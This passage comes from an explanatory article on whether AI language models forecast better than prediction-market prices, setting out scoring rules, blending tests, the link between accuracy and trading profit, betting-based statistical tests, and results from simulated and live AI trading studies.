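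Dominus argues it is fair to report these two without the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the researchers recruited before any of the questions resolved, but a weaker one for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, highlighted Cassi's system because it already ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Many of the questions behind that ranking presumably also count towards the p-value, so any good luck the system had on them would count again.

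It is also unclear how Cassi's system uses market prices. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or aggregate market prices. Copying a single current price would give an edge of about zero, so it cannot explain an edge of 0.0220. Combining prices from several markets might explain it, because the average of several prices can be more accurate than any one of them.

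### Why subtracting the market's score doesn't change a ranking

It may seem that ranking AI systems by their edge over the market would reward original insight, while ranking them by Brier score rewards copying. In fact, the two rankings are identical if everyone answers the same questions. Let M be the market's Brier score on those questions, and let A and B be the scores of two forecasters. Then:

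(M − A) − (M − B) = B − A

When two forecasters' edges are compared, the market's score cancels, so the forecaster with the lower Brier score has the larger edge. The skill score gives the same order because it divides every edge by the same M.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a company that builds forecasting systems, makes this point and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, 14 of the top 15 AI entries had seen the market price, including the first-placed one, a version of GPT-4o. All 130 AI entries had a worse Brier score than the market, so ranking them by edge mostly put those that had stayed closest to the price at the top.

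The two rankings can differ when forecasters answer different questions, because M is no longer the same for everyone. The superforecasters each answered their own selection of questions. The correlation between their rankings by edge and by Brier score was only 0.36, because some had harder questions than others. Vaticinus Research shows that a standard statistical adjustment for question difficulty makes the two rankings identical again.

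The subtraction makes the market's score the zero point. A Brier score of 0.10 could be better or worse than the market's, but an edge of −0.03 shows that a user would have done better to use the market price. An edge near zero could come from a forecaster that copied the price, or from one that found new information but made other mistakes that cancelled out the benefit. Distinguishing these cases requires a different test.

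### Testing for information the price lacks

One approach is to predict outcomes from the market price alone, and then see whether adding the AI's forecast improves the predictions. Vaticinus Research did this with two statistical models. The first applies Platt scaling to the price. The second also includes the log-odds of the AI's forecast:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the forecast

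The researchers fitted a, b and c to resolved questions. The AI's added information is the improvement in the average logarithmic score from the first model to the second, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An AI that copies the market price adds nothing, because the first model already includes that price. An improvement of 0.09 nats means that the second model typically gives about 9% more probability to what happened, for instance 55% instead of 50%.

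A model always fits its own data at least as well with an extra variable as without it, even if the variable is useless. On N questions, a worthless forecast appears to add about 1/(2N) nats, which is 0.01 nats for 50 questions. Vaticinus Research subtracted this amount from every result.

After the correction, AI models in the 25 rounds added an average of about 0.001 nats, and newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters added about 0.09 nats. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 and the models −0.003. The 95% interval for the difference between them runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the superforecasters' lead could be large or very small.

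The result for AI models is an average over about 371,000 forecasts from many models and prompts, including old models such as GPT-3.5. Forecasts from a few systems could therefore contain much information that the price lacks, but results for individual entries are too noisy to identify those systems. Systems from outside teams, many of which used search tools, averaged 0.004 nats, but this fell to almost zero without their best round.

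The figure for superforecasters is less certain because it comes from 23 people in a single round. They may also have had a timing advantage. The preprint appears to use the shown price as its reference, and the superforecasters made their forecasts in the days after ForecastBench recorded that price. Some of their added information could therefore be news that the market price also reflected by the due date. This might help explain why the preprint reports a market Brier score of 0.131 on 56 of the superforecasters' questions, while Dominus reports 0.1003 on 57. But ten days made a much smaller difference in the larger pool of questions, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

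### Blending a forecast with the price

A simpler test is whether a weighted average of the AI's forecast and the market price has a better Brier score than the price alone. It can, even if the AI's own forecasts score worse than the price. Here is an invented example with two events that both happen.

| | Market price | AI forecast | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
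| Second event | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| **Brier score** | **0.130** | **0.185** | **0.106** |

The blend wins because the market and the AI make their large errors on different questions. In general, if the AI's forecast has weight w, then:

Brier score of blend = (1 − w) × market's score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w) × D

D is the average squared difference between the AI's forecast and the market price. If the AI's score is worse than the market's by less than D, blending a small amount of the AI's forecast into the price improves on the market's score. If the AI's forecast were just the price plus random noise, its expected score would be worse by exactly D, and no blend would help.

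Alur and colleagues tried this with their own system, the AIA Forecaster, on 1,610 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology. They chose the weights that gave the best Brier score, and tested the blend on each question using weights fitted to the others.

| Questions | Market | AIA Forecaster | Blend | AI's weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from a liquid prediction market | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
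| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On the larger set, the AI's Brier score was 0.015 worse than the market's, but the blend's was about 0.005 better. By the formula above, the AI's forecasts therefore typically differed from the price by about 20 percentage points. They seem to have contained information that traders had missed, although the market was still more accurate overall. On the ForecastBench questions, the AI did better alone than in the blend, which suggests that the price added little, but the best weights are very uncertain with only 76 questions.

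The evidence from the larger set is also weaker than 1,610 questions suggests. The researchers asked about each of 322 markets on five dates, so there were only 322 separate outcomes. A blend can also beat the price without any new information, because if prices are too extreme, mixing in a constant forecast of 50% would improve them. The statistical model that Vaticinus Research used rescales the price first, which guards against the simplest version of this problem, but a plain weighted average does not.

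Other attempts at blending have had mixed results. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say a particular word or phrase, and found that combining a language model's forecast with the price improved predictions. Tao and colleagues found the opposite on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. Their two blends had Brier scores of 0.189 and 0.179, while the market price alone had 0.176.

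The AIA Forecaster may have succeeded because of how it researched questions. It chose its own searches and combined ten runs, while many of the models in the Vaticinus preprint had no access to news. Tao and colleagues' models had search results but could not choose their own searches, and their errors seemed to come more from missing public information than from misreading it.

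## When does a better forecast earn money, and when does money come without one?

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 40 cents, and an AI gives the event a 70% chance. If the AI buys the contract, it makes money on average if the true chance is above 40%. But the AI's forecast has a better expected Brier score than the price only if the true chance is above 55%, the midpoint between 40% and 70%. If the true chance is 50%, the AI's forecast is off by 20 percentage points and the price by 10, yet the AI makes 10 cents per contract on average.

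A trader can make money just by knowing whether a price is too low or too high. A scoring rule also penalises a forecaster for correcting the price too far, so a profitable AI may still be less accurate than the market.

### How profit depends on accuracy

For one way of betting, a simple formula connects profit to accuracy. The trader buys Yes contracts equal to twice the difference between the forecast and the price, here 2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.6 contracts. (A real trader would multiply every bet by the same large number.) If the forecast is below the price, the trader buys No contracts instead. This is the matching bet for the Brier score, and its expected profit in the example depends on the true chance as follows.

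| True chance | Score edge | Squared disagreement with the price | Expected profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 40% | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 55% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In every row, the profit is the sum of the two columns before it. If p is the forecast, m the price and q the true chance, then:

2(p − m)(q − m) = [(m − q)² − (p − q)²] + (p − m)²

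The left side is the number of contracts times the average gain on each. On the right, the square brackets contain the expected score edge, and the last term is the squared disagreement.

A theorem published in July 2026 extends this to any strictly proper scoring rule, any number of possible outcomes, and trades large enough to move the price:

expected profit = score edge + disagreement − cost of moving the price

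Here the score edge can be measured with any strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. The disagreement term, known as a Bregman divergence, is how much worse the forecast would be expected to score than the price if the price were exactly right. It is never negative, and for the Brier score it is the squared difference between forecast and price.

The cost of moving the price is the extra amount traders pay because their own orders use up the cheapest offers. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, 105 contracts were on offer at 32 cents and further contracts cost 33 cents. Someone who bought 205 would have paid $1 more than if all of them had cost 32 cents.

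The theorem uses the two-outcome version of the Brier score, which doubles the figures in the table. At a true chance of 50%, the score edge becomes −0.06, the disagreement 0.18 and the profit 0.12. The bet also doubles, because the trader buys 0.6 Yes contracts and sells 0.6 No contracts, which is equivalent to buying 1.2 Yes contracts.

Each scoring rule has its own matching bet. For the logarithmic score, the trader buys a number of Yes contracts equal to the difference in log-odds between the forecast and the price, which is about 1.25 in the example. A forecaster who is more accurate than the price makes money on average from the matching bet if the disagreement term is at least as large as the cost of moving the price. But making money doesn't show that the forecaster is more accurate, because the profit can come entirely from the disagreement term.

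Disagreeing with the price isn't enough to earn money. If the price is exactly right, the score edge is negative and cancels the disagreement term, so the expected profit before costs is zero. To make money, an AI has to be on the right side of the price often enough, especially when it disagrees with the price the most.

The matching bet is profitable before costs exactly when blending a small amount of the AI's forecast into the price would give a better Brier score than the price alone. On the 1,610 questions described in the previous section, the squared difference between the AIA Forecaster's forecast and the price averaged about 0.045. Its Brier score was 0.015 worse than the market's, so its matching bets would still have earned about 0.03 per question before spreads and fees.

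Profit has the same weakness as blending. Suppose that contracts priced at 90 cents pay out only 80% of the time. A program that answers 50% to every question would buy No contracts at 10 cents and gain an average of 10 cents on each, even though it uses no information about the events.

The formula also holds for actual outcomes, so researchers can apply it to past bets without knowing the true chances. If the event in the example happens, the AI makes $0.36, of which 0.27 is score edge and 0.09 is disagreement. If it does not happen, the score edge is −0.33 and the disagreement term is still 0.09, so the AI loses $0.24. Averaging these figures over many bets shows how much of a trader's profit came from being more accurate than the price.

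### Order books and automated market makers

In some prediction markets, traders buy from an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and changes its price by a fixed formula after each purchase. Suppose the price rises steadily from 40 to 70 cents as the AI buys 0.6 contracts. The AI pays an average of 55 cents per contract, so its expected profit is positive only if the true chance is above 55%. In that case, the AI's 70% forecast is also more accurate than the original price, which implied 40%.

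The AI pays an extra 15 cents on each of 0.6 contracts, or $0.09 in total, which cancels the disagreement term. Its expected profit therefore equals its score edge. The same is true for any strictly proper scoring rule if the program's price formula is based on that rule and the trader buys until the price equals the forecast. The economist Robin Hanson designed markets of this kind in the early 2000s.

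Profit in such a market would be a good measure of accuracy, but the largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, instead use order books, in which traders buy from each other. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and switched later, partly because order books gave narrower spreads and did not require a subsidy for every market.

In an order book, the cost of moving the price depends on the available offers. A small order in a liquid market barely moves the price, so the trader keeps almost all of the disagreement term. In a thin market, a large order can move the price so far that the cost exceeds that term, so forecasts that make money on $100 bets could lose money on $100,000 bets.

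### How an accurate forecaster can lose money

The simplest reason a better forecast may not earn money is the spread. Suppose the bid is 28 cents, the ask is 32 cents, and a forecaster correctly gives the event a 31% chance. This forecast is more accurate than the midpoint of 30 cents. But buying a contract at 32 cents loses 1 cent on average, and selling one at 28 cents loses 3 cents, so the forecaster's best choice is not to trade.

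A forecaster can also lose by betting the same amount on every question. For example, ten questions might all have a price of 50 cents. On nine of them the forecast is 52% and the true chance is 48%, and on the tenth both are 65%. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market because the price is so far off on the tenth question. However, buying one contract on each question loses 2 cents on average on each of the first nine and gains 15 cents on average on the tenth, for an expected overall loss of 3 cents. The matching bet would have an expected profit because it is more than seven times larger on the tenth question than on the others.

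With three or more outcomes, a forecaster can even lose by choosing the wrong combination of bets on a single question. Many gamblers use the Kelly criterion, a rule published in 1956 by John Kelly of Bell Labs. It maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's money, and thus its long-run growth rate if the forecasts are right. When the prices of all outcomes add up to $1, a Kelly bettor can divide the money among the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. Here is an invented election in which a Kelly bettor has $100.

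| Candidate | Price | Forecast | True chance | Amount spent | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.60 | 50% | 50% | $50 | $41.67 |
| B | $0.39 | 44% | 50% | $44 | $56.41 |
| C | $0.01 | 6% | 0% | $6 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1.00** | **100%** | **100%** | **$100** | **$98.08** |

The forecasts are much closer to the true chances than the prices are. Their squared errors add up to 0.0072, compared with 0.0222 for the prices. The Kelly bettor still loses $1.92 on average because they pay $6 for 600 worthless contracts on candidate C.

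The matching bet avoids this loss. The forecast is 5 percentage points above the price for both B and C, so the bettor buys an equal number of each, for example 100 contracts on B for $39 and 100 on C for $1. The bettor also buys 200 contracts against A for $80. The contracts cost $120 in total and earn an average profit of $30.

A second theorem from July 2026 shows that the matching bet is essentially the only one with a general guarantee. Under any essentially different betting rule, a forecaster can be more accurate than the price and still expect to lose money, even without trading costs. Two rules count as essentially the same if one is a multiple of the other, if they differ only by purchases of one contract on every outcome (which cost $1 and always pay $1), or if they differ only when the forecast is far from the price.

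The theorem matters less for a single yes-or-no question. If the forecast is closer to the true chance than the price is, buying whichever side the forecast favours makes money on average, whatever the size of the bet.

The Kelly criterion fails in the election because the forecaster beats the price on Brier score, while the growth of a Kelly bettor's money depends on logarithmic score. When an outcome occurs, the bettor's money is multiplied by the forecast probability of that outcome divided by its price. The logarithm of this ratio is the forecaster's logarithmic score minus the price's, so the expected growth rate equals the forecaster's expected edge in logarithmic score. In the election, that edge is −0.031. Foster and Hart constructed a similar case, in which the forecaster beats the price under one proper scoring rule and loses to it under another.

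To make money in the long run, Kelly bettors who reinvest their winnings therefore need to be more accurate than the price, at least when accuracy is measured by the logarithmic rule. In the opening example, the AI gives a 70% chance to an event that is priced at 40 cents and has a true chance of 50%. Under the Kelly criterion, it stakes half its money, so each win multiplies its money by 1.75 and each loss halves it. After 50 wins and 50 losses, $1,000 would shrink to about $1.26.

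If the AI staked half as much each time, it would end with about $4,660. This is equivalent to betting on a forecast of 55%, midway between the AI's forecast and the price. The AI's forecasts contain information that the price lacks, but the AI can't grow its money by treating them as exactly right.

A forecaster who beats the market price under a scoring rule that is not strictly proper is not guaranteed a way to profit. One such rule is the hit rate, the share of bets on which a trader picks the winning side. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes finance professor Joshua Della Vedova's analysis of 222 million trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money overall, often because they bought after the price had risen. A trader who buys at 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even.

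### Profit as a statistical test

A large profit can still be strong evidence that market prices were wrong. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposes that anyone who doubts a set of probabilities should bet against them, with real or imaginary money. The factor by which the bettor multiplies the original stake measures the evidence against the probabilities. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention, while a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be considered conclusive.

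Bettors have to declare each bet before the outcome is known, and they can never risk more than their original stake plus their winnings. They can choose each bet as opportunities arise, without a complete plan in advance.

Shafer shows that this multiple is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcomes were under two sets of probabilities. For a Kelly bettor, it is the product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the same product for the market. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, described earlier, picks the forecaster with the larger product, so it would pick the forecaster over the market exactly when a Kelly bettor using the forecaster's probabilities would have made money.

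Ville's inequality limits how likely such a profit is to arise by luck. If all the prices are fair, the chance of ever multiplying a stake by K is at most 1/K. This is because fair bets do not change the average amount of money a trader has. If many traders start with the same stake and each stops betting once they have K times as much, their average at the end cannot exceed the stake. If more than 1 in K of them reached the target, their money alone would push the average above the stake, since nobody can end up with less than zero. Fees and spreads only make the target harder to reach.

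The word "ever" matters because traders tend to report their results when they are ahead. Many standard statistical tests become unreliable if researchers keep collecting data until the result looks good. The statistician Peter Grunwald points out in slides on Shafer's proposal that Ville's inequality controls the error rate as evidence accumulates, even across several studies.

The founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026), an announcement by an investor in Preseen, gives the final amount as roughly $1.9 million. The higher figure is about 57,000 times the starting amount. If Kalshi's prices were fair, a given trader would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into that much.

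That calculation assumes the trader never risked more than the original $35 and its winnings. Neither account mentions whether the trader made later deposits. If the trader had deposited $2,000 altogether, the factor would be 1,000 instead of 57,000.

In the slides *Testing by Betting*, Shafer (2020) warns that people can appear successful by betting more when they are behind. For example, a gambler could bet $1 on a coin toss and double the bet after every loss, stopping at the first win. With enough money to cover ten losses in a row, the gambler has a 99.9% chance of ending up $1 ahead. This may look like turning $1 into $2, but the gambler was risking $1,023, so the money grew by a factor of only 1,024/1,023.

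The number of people trying also matters. If 1,000 traders each started with $35 and faced fair prices, the chance that at least one would reach $2 million could be as high as 1.8%. With 57,000 traders, that limit rises to nearly 100%. Those traders would have staked about $2 million between them, so one winner would only have recovered the group's money. Shafer gives a similar example of a scientist who bets $1 on each of 20 experiments and wins $20 on the last one, making no profit overall.

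There are many traders, and the successful ones are much more likely to tell their story to a journalist or attract an investor. Nobody knows how many others to count alongside them. CBS News reported in November 2026 that more than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the U.S. midterms lost money (*Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*). A Bloomberg analysis republished by The Edge Singapore counted 823 high-volume users who had each made over $100,000 since the start of 2025.

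Either correction alone would still leave fairly strong evidence against fair prices. Together they could remove it, because a factor of 1,000 is unremarkable if 1,000 people tried. However, the chance of such a gain by luck is usually well below the limit of 1/K. To come close to that limit, a trader would have to bet almost everything repeatedly, for example by doubling the money about 16 times in a row. Traders with no advantage who made many small bets would be far less likely to reach $2 million. A full list of trades and deposits would therefore be much more informative than the starting and final amounts.

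Even if luck is ruled out, this test shows only that the trader found prices that were wrong at the time of the trade, not how the trader found them.

### Profits that need no better judgment of events

Some traders profit by being faster than others. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes a Polymarket account that reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month. It traded contracts on cryptocurrency prices over 15-minute periods, and bought whenever Polymarket lagged behind the cryptocurrency exchanges. Its money grew more than 1,300-fold, so it would easily pass Shafer's test, but the account was reacting to current prices elsewhere and did not need to forecast well.

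Arbitrage profits from prices that contradict each other. Suppose a Yes contract on a city getting more than 2 inches of rain costs 25 cents, and a No contract on it getting more than 3 inches costs 70 cents. A trader who buys both pays 95 cents and receives at least $1 however much it rains. Finance Magnates cites an estimate from August 2025 that arbitrage traders had made roughly $40 million on Polymarket.

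Market makers earn the spread that other traders pay. If they buy a contract at 28 cents from one person and sell it at 32 cents to another, they make 4 cents without any view about the event. Their main risk is trading with someone who knows more than they do.

This may help explain how automated traders in Della Vedova's data earned $133 million while picking the winning side only 49.9% of the time. Della Vedova concludes that traders profit from getting good prices, and that this has almost nothing to do with how well they forecast. Quantpedia attributes about 70% of the automated traders' advantage to timing. On average, they bought more than eight days before a market resolved, while casual traders bought about three days before.

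However, timing can depend on forecasting. Someone who buys at 50 cents before the price rises to 85 may have foreseen the event, or may just have bought early. It is also unclear how many of these accounts used AI to make forecasts. According to The Edge Singapore, Della Vedova counted any account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active, or made 1,000 trades in total.

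Inside information can be very profitable. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes an account that made roughly $485,000 from $38,500 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It placed its largest trades a few hours before the public learned of the military operation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* mentions a Google engineer who made over $1 million using confidential data about searches. Tampering may be another way to profit. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor to win bets on the weather.

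Traders can also profit by reading the resolution rules more carefully than others do. Astral Codex Ten describes people who exploit differences between a question's formal criteria and how most readers would understand it. On Polymarket, traders staked over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. To bet well, they had to judge what would count as a suit as well as predict what Zelensky would wear.

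A Brier score comparison excludes some of these sources of profit but not all. Arbitrage and market making don't affect a forecaster's score. Speed has little effect if researchers record the forecast and the price at the same moment, although an AI that reads the news faster than traders do could still score better. Inside information and careful reading of the rules improve the score because they help predict how a question will resolve.

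Total profit also depends on how many bets a trader makes. Astral Codex Ten notes that a person may need hours to find and research a mispriced market, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week, so it could earn far more than a human superforecaster whose individual forecasts are just as good. But the supply of mispriced markets is limited. The founder who reported the $2 million profit did not expect the AI to multiply its money as much again, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people were using AI to compete for the rest.

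## Have AI forecasters beaten market prices so far?

Several AI models have narrowly beaten market prices in simulated trading, and one made a profit with real money over 26 days. But in a test that hid the price from the models, all of them were less accurate than the market. Claude Sonnet 5 beat the market in the simulation but not in the price-hidden test, so the result depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

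### Profits in simulated trading

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, tested the matching bet from the previous section on 94,453 AI forecasts about sports, politics, economics and cryptocurrency events on Kalshi and Polymarket. (One of the authors works for Kalshi's research arm.) The forecasts came from 14 models, which made up 18 entrants because some ran with several prompts.

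The researchers paired each forecast with the bid and ask prices at the time. They split a fixed budget among the markets, betting more where the forecast was further from the price, and assumed their orders never moved the price. Here are six of the entrants.

| Entrant | Score edge (95% interval) | Return on money staked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (better of two prompts) | 0.0076 (0.0014 to 0.0136) | 39% (27% to 51%) |
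| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0039 (0.0008 to 0.0073) | 29% (17% to 43%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0033 (0.0003 to 0.0067) | 27% (14% to 41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0028 (0.0002 to 0.0057) | 26% (13% to 39%) |
| GPT-5.5 (best of three prompts) | −0.0059 (−0.0129 to 0.0009) | 17% (2% to 33%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 (−0.0410 to −0.0268) | −7% (−13% to 0%) |

These edges may use the two-outcome version of the Brier score, in which case they are half as large on the scale used here.

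Five of the 18 entrants had a significantly positive edge: the first four in the table and Gemini 3.1 Pro with its other prompt. If none of the 18 were truly better than the market, fewer than one would pass this test by luck on average. But entrants that answered many of the same questions could have been lucky together.

GPT-5.5 made money even though its forecasts were less accurate than market prices. Its errors reduced its return by 15 percentage points, but the disagreement term added 32.

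The returns also depended on the betting method. With equal stakes on every market, Gemini's return would have been about 9% instead of 39%. Under a version of the Kelly criterion that allowed borrowing, Gemini would have lost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol would have multiplied its money by about 13. The two models were similarly accurate, so a large gain from reinvested winnings is weak evidence of good forecasting.

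The simulated returns appear to exclude exchange fees, but fees alone could not have eliminated the highest returns. Under the Kalshi fees listed in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for AI trading agents, accepting a standing offer always costs less than 7 cents per dollar staked, before rounding. Posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it costs a quarter as much.

The assumption that orders never move the price is more serious. In January 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 98% chance that Dallas would get more than 2 inches of rain that month. Gemini 3 forecast 22%, partly because Kalshi's prices implied an even higher chance of more than 3 inches, which can't be more likely than more than 2. The simulated trader bought No contracts at 5 cents and made a profit of 19 times its stake. A price that far off may be a leftover offer in a market where hardly anyone trades, and a real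 trader might have found only a few dollars' worth of contracts at 5 cents.

### A month of live trading

Gu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the system looked for markets closing in 2 to 14 days, searched Google, made forecasts and adjusted its positions. It ended with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

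One of its trades was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. On April 22, a Yes contract cost 66 cents. Gemini lowered its forecast to 31% because the order then in the news dated from April 18, a day too early to count. The president signed none that week, and the system made $19.23 on the market, about 12% of its total profit. It profited by reading the dates more carefully than other traders, which helps with this kind of contract but is only a small part of forecasting.

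The pilot is weak evidence by itself. The system multiplied its money by 1.8, and by Ville's inequality, a trader facing fair prices could have up to a 55% chance of doing that at some point. The true chance was probably much lower, because the system spread its money over 129 markets. Its annualized Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12, which suggests a real advantage of very uncertain size.

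The researchers helped the system by choosing where and when it could trade. They excluded markets on what someone will say, where language models tend to do badly, and had the system stop trading three hours before each event. They also dropped a market on the "top AI model" of April because its rules didn't specify which ranking to use, and it is unclear whether the system had already traded in it. Even with only $200 to trade, the system found a counterparty for just 236 of its 396 orders, whereas a simulation fills every order.

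### A test that hid the price

Tao and colleagues got a much less favourable result in November 2026. They took their questions from markets open in mid-September, about two thirds on Kalshi and the rest on Polymarket, and 144 of the questions have settled. They recorded search results every two days while the questions were open, removed anything that showed the market price, and gave all the models the same results.

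| Forecaster | Brier score at the last forecast |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

All five models were significantly less accurate than the market over the whole period. On standard sports bets, which made up more than half the data, the four main models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. Almost all of the gap came from other topics, such as album sales and awards. For one album, the highest projection in the search results was 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Traders may have been following sales data that the search tools did not find.

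The models sometimes updated faster than the market. For example, when review scores for one release came out above a question's threshold, the models raised their forecasts sharply, while the market price stayed below 50%. The question resolved Yes.

The researchers then simulated betting $1 whenever a forecast differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points, and counted half the spread and Kalshi's fee as expenses. Holding the contracts until the market settled lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar for the four main models, although the 95% intervals ran from losses of more than 20 cents to gains of about 20. Selling at the next forecast, usually two days later, lost 11 to 14 cents. Prices tended to move away from the models' forecasts, which suggests that the people on the other side of the trades were often better informed.

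Gemini 3.8 Flash was also allowed to see the prices and choose its own trades. It lost about 5 cents per dollar, again with a wide interval.

Better betting would probably not have helped much. Across all dates, the four models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.224, against 0.199 for the market and 0.205 for an equal blend of the two. The blending formula given earlier puts the squared difference between the models' average forecast and the price at about 0.026. The matching bet earns the score edge plus this squared difference, so it would have earned −0.025 + 0.026, which is roughly zero, before costs.

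### Results in thin markets

In another test, AI systems did about as well as the market, but many of the markets were tiny. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models to forecast events as of July 1, 2026, using an archive and a filtered web search. Polymarket prices were available for comparison on 54 questions. The search tool blocked prediction-market sites, so the models could not easily copy the prices.

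With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index, and three were slightly ahead. All eight trailed the market when they could not search. Fifty-four questions are too few to establish the three models' small lead, and the researchers did not test whether the models could have made money.

The comparison may also have favoured the models. On 19 of the 54 questions, the Polymarket contract used a different source or a different rule for postponed events, so its price was a forecast of something slightly different. The 33 questions that came directly from Polymarket had a median lifetime trading volume of only $10,400, so their prices may reflect the views of very few people.

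*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices before the 2024 US election with forecasts from well-known statistical models based on polls, rather than AI language models. It calculates the returns, before fees, of a hypothetical trader who bought one contract per day in each race, on whichever side was priced below a model's forecast.

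| Races | Amount traded on Kalshi | Return per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | −$0.92 to −$1.00 |
| Seven battleground states | Part of $48 million for all states | −$0.50 to −$0.83 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | −$0.07 to $0.05 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | $0.58 |

The House result comes from one model, FiveThirtyEight's, which had a Brier score of 0.192 in those districts, compared with Kalshi's 0.241. The House markets had opened only six days before the election and drew about $10,000 each, similar to the typical Polymarket question in the test by Wang and colleagues. A model that beats prices in such small markets may not beat prices in a busy one.

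The large losses in the presidential race are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because bets placed on many different days all depended on one outcome. Donald Trump had about a 50% chance in the poll-based models and a somewhat higher chance on Kalshi, so a trader who followed the models mostly bet on Kamala Harris and lost when Trump won. The battleground state results were not independent of that outcome either, since Trump won all seven.

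### What companies report

The largest claimed profits come from companies that sell AI forecasts. One is the company whose account turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi. In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described a second, FutureSearch, which said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, meaning one designed not to depend on whether the market as a whole rises or falls. FutureSearch also reported beating Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both companies, though he acknowledges that FutureSearch's result could be luck. His article includes no trading records for either company.

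The simulation offers a rough check on the Kalshi account. At a return of 30% on money staked, a trader would have to reinvest everything about 42 times in a row to turn $35 into $2 million, or once every five days for seven months. This is possible when many markets close within a week, but a trader with hundreds of thousands of dollars would struggle to place it all at good prices. The trader would therefore need to earn higher returns than the simulation found, take larger risks, or profit from something other than forecasting.

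### Why do the results differ?

Claude Sonnet 5 earned a 26% return in the simulation but was the least accurate of the five models in the test that hid the price. The model's strength cannot explain this.

Part of the difference in profit comes from the betting method. With equal stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would have returned about 6% in the simulation. In the other test, it lost about 4% with equal stakes, with a 95% interval from −24% to 19%. That interval includes 6%, so the two results are compatible, and the other test was too small to rule out a modest profit.

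Access to the price explains much of the difference in accuracy. At least some of the models in the simulation study could see market data, since Gemini 3 commented on the Dallas prices in its reasoning. Its forecasts were within 5 percentage points of the price 81% of the time. A system like this mostly follows the market and departs from it when it finds a specific reason. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the price, its average gap to the market fell from 0.028 to 0.010. Any trader can see the price, so using it does not invalidate a profit, but the result then tests whether the AI can correct the market, not whether it could replace it.

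Research tools also affect accuracy. Switching Gemini 3.8 Flash to another search provider changed its Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by at most 0.027 when given the same search results. Wang and colleagues found that the models that read the most pages gained the most from search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but with search it read less than one page per question and several other models overtook it.

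Newer models seem to do better against market prices. In an older set of forecasts that Gu and colleagues analysed, ten of 12 entrants were less accurate than the market and lost between 4% and 13%. Only Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 made money. But in the test that hid the price, the newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, still did worse than the market.

The choice of markets also affects the results. Tao and colleagues left out markets with near-certain prices, like the one in Dallas. A trader can instead look for mispriced markets. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents by letting them trade, the agents can search all of Polymarket for them. An agent that is worse than the market on most questions could profit by betting only on the few where it has found an error, while an accuracy test would count all its other forecasts against it.

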